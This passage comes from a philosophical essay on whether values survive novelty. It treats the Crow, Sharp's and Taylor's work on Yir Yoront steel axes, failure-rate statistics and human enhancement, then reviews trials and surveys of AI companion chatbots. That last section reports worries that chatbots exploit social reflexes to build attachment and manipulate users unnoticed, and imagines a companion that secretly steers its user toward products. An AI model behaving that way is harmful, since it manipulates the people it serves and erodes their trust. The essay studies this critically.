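The Crow also lived through great novelty without being conquered. They acquired horses during the eighteenth century and became mounted buffalo hunters, so the way of life whose loss Lear describes was partly a response to something new. Horses changed how the Crow hunted, fought and measured wealth, but apparently they could still understand their own lives.

One comparison cannot settle the matter, but it suggests that life on the reservation did damage more because of what the Crow had lost than because it was new. White hunters had killed most of the buffalo, and the government decided where the Crow could live. These losses could have made people desperate even if the situation had been entirely familiar. The collapse is therefore weak evidence that unfamiliar situations make values fail, though it does show how much values depend on the activities that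 give people a use for them.

The recovery also gives the skeptic some support. Under extreme pressure, people extended courage to a situation it had never covered by drawing on their own culture. But the elders had interpreted the dream decades before the Crow settled on the reservation, which is more warning than most societies get. The new idea of courage is also thinner and gives less guidance than the old one, since it requires facing the future honestly but doesn't specify what to do once it arrives. And Plenty Coups, who did most to create it, apparently felt that his life had ended when the buffalo disappeared. Outsiders such as Lear admire the result, but if Plenty Coups did not, the two groups disagree and the case stays undecided by the test proposed earlier.

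### Steel axes in Cape York

Many textbooks present the Yir Yoront, an Aboriginal people of northern Australia, as a society undone by steel axes. The anthropologist Sharp described them in *Steel axes for stone-age Australians* (1952), drawing on fieldwork among them and their neighbours between 1933 and 1935. Men made and owned the stone axes, using stone heads they got from trading partners to the south. Women and children used the axes every day but had to ask men to lend them one. Missionaries then began giving steel axes to women and young people as well as men, and some older men had to start borrowing axes from them.

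Sharp thought the damage went deeper than lost status. In his account, each clan had a set of totems, things linked to it by myths about its ancestors, and the clans' totems together covered everything in the world. The stone axe was one clan's totem, but no myth explained where steel axes came from. The steel axe, he wrote, was "hacking at the supports of the entire cultural system". He expected the Yir Yoront to abandon their beliefs and become anxious or apathetic, until missionaries helped them build a new culture.

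In 1968 the anthropologist John Taylor went to live at Edward River to see what had happened. The settlement's population of about 280 included some Yir Yoront and many of their neighbours, to whom Sharp's prediction also applied. Taylor reports in *Goods and Gods* that children and adults could still recite their main totems, and that few people still went to church, although the Anglican mission had baptised almost everyone. Men still owned the axes, which women had to borrow.

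People had added to their myths to account for the newcomers. In one story, two brothers set fire to a large grass hut full of sleeping people. Taylor thinks somebody had inserted a few sentences about what happened to them. In these sentences, those who escaped unburnt became white people, those a little burnt became Chinese or of mixed descent, and the worst burnt became spirits of the clan that owned the story. In another myth, God offered the ancestors guns, books and pencils, but they found writing too hard and gave everything back. Many people also identified the Christian God with Poonchr, a mythical being who already lived in the sky.

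They also changed their rituals. Custom required people to leave the place where someone had died, which was easy when houses were palm-thatch shelters. This became impractical when the government built permanent housing, so people developed a ceremony, with dances partly borrowed from the Torres Strait Islands, after which another family could move into the house. They dropped some old ceremonies too. The last large initiation took place in 1946, and nobody performed rites to increase the supply of game once the settlement had a shop.

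Taylor traces Sharp's mistake to a single clan of about 40 people, for which Sharp had listed more than 220 totems. If all 26 clans had owned as many and shared as few with other clans, they would have had some 5,000 totems in total, a nearly complete catalogue of the world with no room for anything new. Taylor never found lists anywhere near that long. People at Edward River did not expect to own a story for everything, and assumed that white people had the stories for white people's things. Taylor thinks the anxiety Sharp had seen was mostly short-term worry about getting European goods, which people relieved by inviting missionaries to set up a station.

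Taylor's follow-up is a rare example of a researcher checking a predicted collapse, and the prediction failed. But he also found widespread alcohol abuse, rape, neglected children and fights that fairly often ended in killing, for which tradition "clearly has no remedy". People recognised that their rules did not cover alcohol, and when drinking caused trouble they told each other, "We don't have the story for that thing." Decades later they still had no rule that worked.

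Separating novelty from conquest is harder here than for the Crow. *Of acts and axes* (Taylor 1984) describes a clash in which cattle drovers reckoned they had killed at least 30 Aboriginal people. From the 1880s, Europeans took up large areas of land nearby. At the settlement, white staff ran the workplaces and missionaries banned old ways of settling disputes. The Queensland government expected better housing and imposed routines to turn Edward River into an ordinary country town, but Taylor found that this failed too. People with so little control over their own affairs would have struggled to make rules about drink even if they had known which rules they wanted. The axes were just as foreign as the alcohol and arrived under many of the same pressures, yet people coped with them, so neither conquest nor novelty alone can explain the difference.

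### What thirty successes would prove

Suppose a historian lists 30 moral shocks and finds that people absorbed all of them. If each shock had the same chance p of ending in failure, the chance of 30 successes in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians commonly set this equal to 5 percent:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/30 = 10 percent

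The exact answer is 9.5 percent. The shortcut of dividing three by the number of cases is called the rule of three, and medical researchers use it when a new drug has not yet caused a serious side effect. The true failure rate could be far below 10 percent, but the record does not rule out that rate. If it were 10 percent, the chance of at least one failure in the next ten shocks would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent.

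The limit rises if the cases are not independent, as when thirty countries copy the same definition of brain death from one another. If the list contains only ten independent cases, the failure rate could be as high as 26 percent. A single failure among 30 independent cases would also raise the limit, to about 15 percent, so the limit depends a good deal on how the historian classifies a case like the Crow.

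Missing cases can matter even more. A society that falls apart may leave few records, and its survivors may join their neighbours. Suppose that every success enters the record but only one failure in five does. Thirty recorded successes and no recorded failures would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 34 percent. The record can also overstate failure, because a dramatic collapse makes a better story. Teachers have assigned Sharp's prediction far more often than Taylor's correction. Historians should therefore list the novelties, perhaps every major new tool that reached a region in a given century, before looking up what happened.

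All these calculations assume that future shocks will resemble past ones, and a statistical rule cannot justify that assumption. Future shocks may be faster. Americans took 13 years to get from the Harvard committee to a model law on brain death, and voters who could copy themselves would overwhelm an election long before that. Scale also matters, because a community can usually rely on the rest of its way of life while it repairs one part, but the Crow could not. Reversibility matters too, because a legislature can change a legal definition of death but cannot restore a buffalo herd or consult a generation that no longer exists.

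Whether a historical change counts as a moral failure can depend on who judges it. People alive today are descended from those who adapted, and often approve of what their ancestors became. Most would not want to return to the eighteenth century, but many people of that century would have been horrified by modern marriage, religion or work. This could be because of moral progress, or because a whole civilisation got used to the changes. The clearest failures are those that people condemned at the time as well as later. Slavery is one example, since the enslaved would have condemned it if asked.

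### Changing the people who judge

Bakker can accept most of this history and still reject the conclusion. In the postscript to *Crash Space*, he expects changes to our surroundings to cause local trouble, and changes to ourselves to disturb every situation at once. Ventilators, horses and axes are all changes to our surroundings. If the two kinds of change differ as much as he thinks, thirty successes with the first kind are little evidence about how we would handle the second.

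Buchanan counts literacy as an enhancement, so he can reply that people have been changing themselves for a long time. Learning to read reorganises part of the brain but leaves guilt, fear and affection roughly as they were, so a society of readers can still notice and care when something has gone wrong. Bakker's Augmentation Paradox is more worrying for changes to the capacities people need to correct their mistakes.

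One technology in the record, alcohol, does act directly on those capacities. It weakens restraint and dulls concern about tomorrow, and it was the novelty for which Edward River had no remedy. This fits Bakker's view better than anything else in the two histories, but it is only a hint, because conquest had also weakened the community. Many other societies have lived with alcohol for thousands of years and made rules about it, though drink still kills large numbers of people in them every year. Its effects also wear off by morning, which gives drinkers a chance to regret what they did, while a lasting change to the same feelings might not give people that chance.

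There is also a case for changing people to keep their values working. Danaher, in *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, starts from the philosopher G. A. Cohen's view that people have reason to keep something valuable even when they could replace it with something better. Someone who loves their dog may refuse to exchange it for another, even one they would come to love more. Danaher argues that machines which take over work, government decisions and personal tasks threaten much of what people now value. If enhancement can help protect those things, people who want to preserve present values should make developing it a priority.

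In Danaher's example, a hospital plans to replace a surgeon with a robot that is more precise and never gets tired. Patients may do better, but the surgeon would lose a skill that took a lifetime to master and gave life much of its meaning. A basic income would replace the surgeon's pay but not the mastery, the usefulness or the respect of colleagues. Instead of replacing the surgeon, the hospital could invest in drugs that steady the surgeon's hands, improve concentration and reduce fatigue.

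Buchanan similarly writes that people will have to enhance themselves in some ways to keep good things they now enjoy. Cohen thought his view counted against enhancement. In *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (2013), Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu find that argument less convincing than it first appears. They think his view can even support some enhancements, such as drugs that help people keep a relationship they value. *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* draws the limit at changes that would undermine human nature, although people who disagree about enhancement also tend to disagree about where that limit lies.

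Danaher is right that leaving people as they are does not keep their values safe, since the world around them will change anyway. His argument works best for enhancements that protect a valued activity without changing how people judge it. A drug that only steadies a surgeon's hands does not change the guilt the surgeon feels after a careless operation. Another drug might improve concentration by dulling that guilt, and a hospital that compared the two drugs for a year might find equally low error rates in both groups.

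## AI companions as a case in progress

Bakker expects most changes to people's surroundings to cause only local trouble, but he is far more worried about the arrival of machines that people respond to as if they were human. He gave his reasons in "Artificial Meaning", an essay he posted on his blog, Three Pound Brain, in September 2025 and thinks he wrote in 2017. Tens of millions of people now use AI companions, which are chatbots that act as friends, partners or confidants. Nobody knows yet how this will turn out, so both sides can still commit to predictions.

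### Reflexes that evolved for other people

People need very little information to see a mind. Almost everyone who watches a famous animation of a few moving shapes sees characters with motives. Bakker also describes experiments with Cyberball, a game of catch that participants play on a screen while lying in a brain scanner. Participants believe the other two players are human, but a program controls both and eventually stops throwing them the ball. The exclusion activates some of the same brain regions as physical pain.

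Such quick responses served people well because they were nearly always triggered by other people with similar needs and limits. A chatbot can trigger them with nobody behind the kind words, and its owner profits from learning which words create trust and attachment. Bakker compares chatbots to invasive species. He also thinks people learn to live together through rejection and criticism, and fears that those with endlessly agreeable companions will become too touchy to tolerate one another.

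In two posts from April 2026, Bakker extends the argument to trust. Mythos, a new model from the AI company Anthropic, had found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software. The software had been usable partly because so few people could find its flaws, and Bakker argues that human cooperation relies on the same kind of ignorance. He quotes the linguist Edward Sapir, who described nonverbal communication as a code "written nowhere, known by none, and understood by all". Bakker argues that once AI systems can read that code, companies can use it to manipulate people without their feeling any pressure, and people will lose their reasons to trust each other.

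Bakker argues that manipulation threatens everyone, not just the vulnerable, and points out that about a quarter of the prisoners freed by the Innocence Project, which works to overturn wrongful convictions, had confessed. But human detectives obtained those confessions. This kind of manipulation is familiar, and societies have responded with rules such as the right to a lawyer. AI may make manipulation much easier and more constant, but the example doesn't support his conclusion that any intelligence able to exploit social reflexes is "toxic to society, full stop".

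Bakker gives no date or measure for the collapse he expects. The table lists what his view and the absorption reply each imply for three norms.

| Norm | If companions create a crash region | If moral practice absorbs them |
|---|---|---|
| Friendship | People call a companion a friend but cannot settle what that commits them to. Long-term users neglect human friends and stop minding. | People find a place for companions, perhaps between a diary and a pen friend, and keep their human friends. |
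| Honesty | People cannot tell sincere warmth from manufactured warmth, and begin to distrust it in each other. | People discount a machine's warmth as they discount a salesperson's smile, and go on trusting their friends. |
| Care | Views on whether software needs care depend on how a company designs it, and some people look after it while relatives go without. | People agree on who is responsible when a companion harms someone, and use software to support human care. |

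### A month with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice, making nine groups. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Because no group went without a chatbot, the time of year could explain both changes.

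Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels. The trial cannot show that daily use affects loneliness, although one heading in the paper uses the word "impacts". Participants decided for themselves how long to chat, and someone having a bad month may both feel lonelier and chat more. The researchers did assign the conversation topics, so the differences between topic groups are better evidence of cause. People assigned to discuss personal matters ended up slightly lonelier than those free to choose their topics, but less dependent on the chatbot.

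In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a popular companion, or playing word games. They found no overall difference in social health or relationships between the two groups. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, four weeks later, the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion.

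SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) reports an experiment that the psychologist Ruo-Ning Li led with nearly 300 new university students. For two weeks, some texted a fellow student they had never met, others talked to a chatbot designed to be as supportive as possible, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot did no measurable harm, but it helped no more than the journal did.

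### Liking it less and wanting it more

Bakker's claim about social cues gets more support from a trial that varied them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted the internal workings of a language model to produce five versions. The warmest joked, professed feelings and tried to build a relationship, while the coldest avoided all this. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

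In the first session, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was only 4 points. Yet people with the warmer versions felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future, while their emotional and social health was no better.

These results are a problem for the unfamiliarity reply, because people found the warmer versions less appealing as they got used to them, but their attachment did not weaken. But people already know from things like cigarettes what it is to want something more while enjoying it less, and they have developed habits and rules for dealing with it. The warmer versions also produced only about one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people.

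The trial's effect on beliefs is closer to the kind of failure that the crash claim predicts. A month with a warmer version of the model moved participants about 5 points towards believing that AI is really conscious, though most still doubted it. Kirk and colleagues had only made the model friendlier, which is hardly evidence that it feels anything. If people's views on whether software can suffer depend on the tone a company chooses, so will their views on whether it deserves care. The shift was small, though, and nobody tested whether it would last after participants discussed what had caused it.

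*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied whom people turn to for comfort. Participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with a human or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them, regardless of preference, to text with one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70 percent of those who had talked to an AI wanted an AI next time, compared with 46 percent of those who had talked to a human.

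Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, but it doesn't yet suggest a crash, because the two groups had learned different things. People who talked to an AI found it more supportive than they had expected, and people who talked to a human found the human less judgmental. A stricter test would give everyone both conversations and vary only the order. The human was also a stranger, so the result is weak evidence about whether people would choose an AI over a friend.

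### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can also take AI away from people who already rely on it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users from AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, which means roughly 54 percent of them were less lonely than the average person in the one-day group. They also met more people in person, and the difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after they could use AI again. Their general wellbeing did not change.

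More people dropped out of the one-day group (26 percent) than the two-week group (14 percent). This could distort the comparison, although correcting for dropouts gave similar results. Participants also knew which group they were in, and may have made an effort to see people because they expected to miss the AI.

If the effect is real, it supports Bakker's worry about isolation more than his explanation. These people mostly used AI for practical tasks, and only 3 percent of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Without AI, some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. A satnav could reduce human contact in the same way, by saving drivers from asking for directions, without triggering any social reflexes.

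### What surveys add

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33 percent had used AI as a companion, while about 93 percent had at least one strong in-person friendship. In most countries, young people were more likely to rate their AI companionship medium than high or low. So far, AI companionship seems to add to friendship more than it replaces it.

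Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but the researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports that in an 11-country survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, most of those with a companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. This could mean that teenagers are confiding in companions instead of people, or that they are telling software what they would otherwise have told nobody.

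Following the same people over time helps only partly. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play characters, partners and confidants, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Users who were still heavily involved with their chatbots spent less time with people in person and had lower wellbeing. But the researchers measured all three in the same follow-up survey, so some of these users might have lost friends for another reason and turned to a chatbot afterwards.

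### Laws, age limits and manners

Governments and companies have begun to respond. Since November 2025, New York has required companies that offer AI companions to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person, and to refer those who mention suicide to crisis services. A similar California law took effect in January 2026. It also requires companies to keep sexually explicit material from users they know to be minors and to remind those users to take breaks, and it lets injured users sue. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, after families sued it over the deaths of young users.

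Each of these rules slightly extends an existing value. The reminders apply the norm that nobody should pose as something they are not. The age limits treat companions like alcohol or gambling. The rule about suicide is the largest extension, because it gives companies that sell comfort some of the duties of a person comforting someone.

None of these laws deals with what Bakker fears most. A reminder prevents deception, but the participants in the British trial knew they were talking to an AI and became attached anyway. An age limit assumes that adults can judge for themselves, which Bakker denies. Even if a rule only limits damage, people might still accept it after careful thought, as most accept seat belts. The laws show that governments can respond to harms they recognise, but he predicts harm that people don't feel.

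Manners are changing too, though what the changes mean is unclear. At the end of their month, 44 percent of the participants in Kirk and colleagues' study chose to say goodbye to the AI, although it took extra time. They were about twice as likely to do so as people who had talked to it only once. A skeptic can interpret this as the start of a new etiquette, and Bakker as a reflex triggered by a machine. Researchers could ask participants whether leaving without saying goodbye would have been rude, and whether they still thought so after discussing it.

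People have yet to settle some harder questions: whether a company may delete a companion that someone loves, whether telling it a friend's secret betrays the friend, and whether a romance with it is unfaithful to a spouse. Familiar analogies include, in the same order, a landlord's duty to give notice, a private diary and an affair conducted by letter. If, after years of living with companions, people still cannot find answers they accept, that will be better evidence of a crash than the present uncertainty.

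### Which later observations would help

Serious harm to some users would not establish a crash region. Drinking, gambling and some human friendships also ruin lives, so the failures would have to exceed those in comparable familiar cases. Such comparisons matter because, without the word games in the trial, researchers might have mistaken an ordinary habit for a special dependence on companions. Harm can also occur while people's values work well, as when a family that sues over a child's death can readily say what went wrong.

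Widespread contentment among users would prove just as little. They may be content because their early fears were mistaken, or because they have forgotten what they once expected of a friend. Zhang and colleagues reached 439 people again, and 108 of them had stopped using Character.AI. Their reasons for stopping could help show what current users no longer notice. Researchers could also ask long-term users about a bad companion, such as one that secretly steers its user towards certain products.

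Bakker's prediction about trust needs evidence from whole communities, because it also covers people who never use a companion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 percent of people in each of two groups of towns say they can usually tell when a neighbour is sincere. Ten years later, the figure is 60 percent where companions spread early and 67 percent where they spread late. If the towns were otherwise alike, companions would be the likely cause of the extra 7-point fall in the early group. A later recovery in that group would favour the absorption reply. If trust kept falling despite long experience and new rules, and both users and informed non-users regretted it, Bakker would have a strong case.

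People who have had AI companions since childhood may be the most informative group. The longest trial described here lasted a month, which is too short to show whether someone has failed to learn how to cope with other people. Researchers could follow children with and without companions into their twenties and record how often they make up with a friend after a quarrel. Families choose whether to allow companions, so the comparison would be most convincing where some children had gone without one because of an age limit or a late launch rather than their parents' decision.
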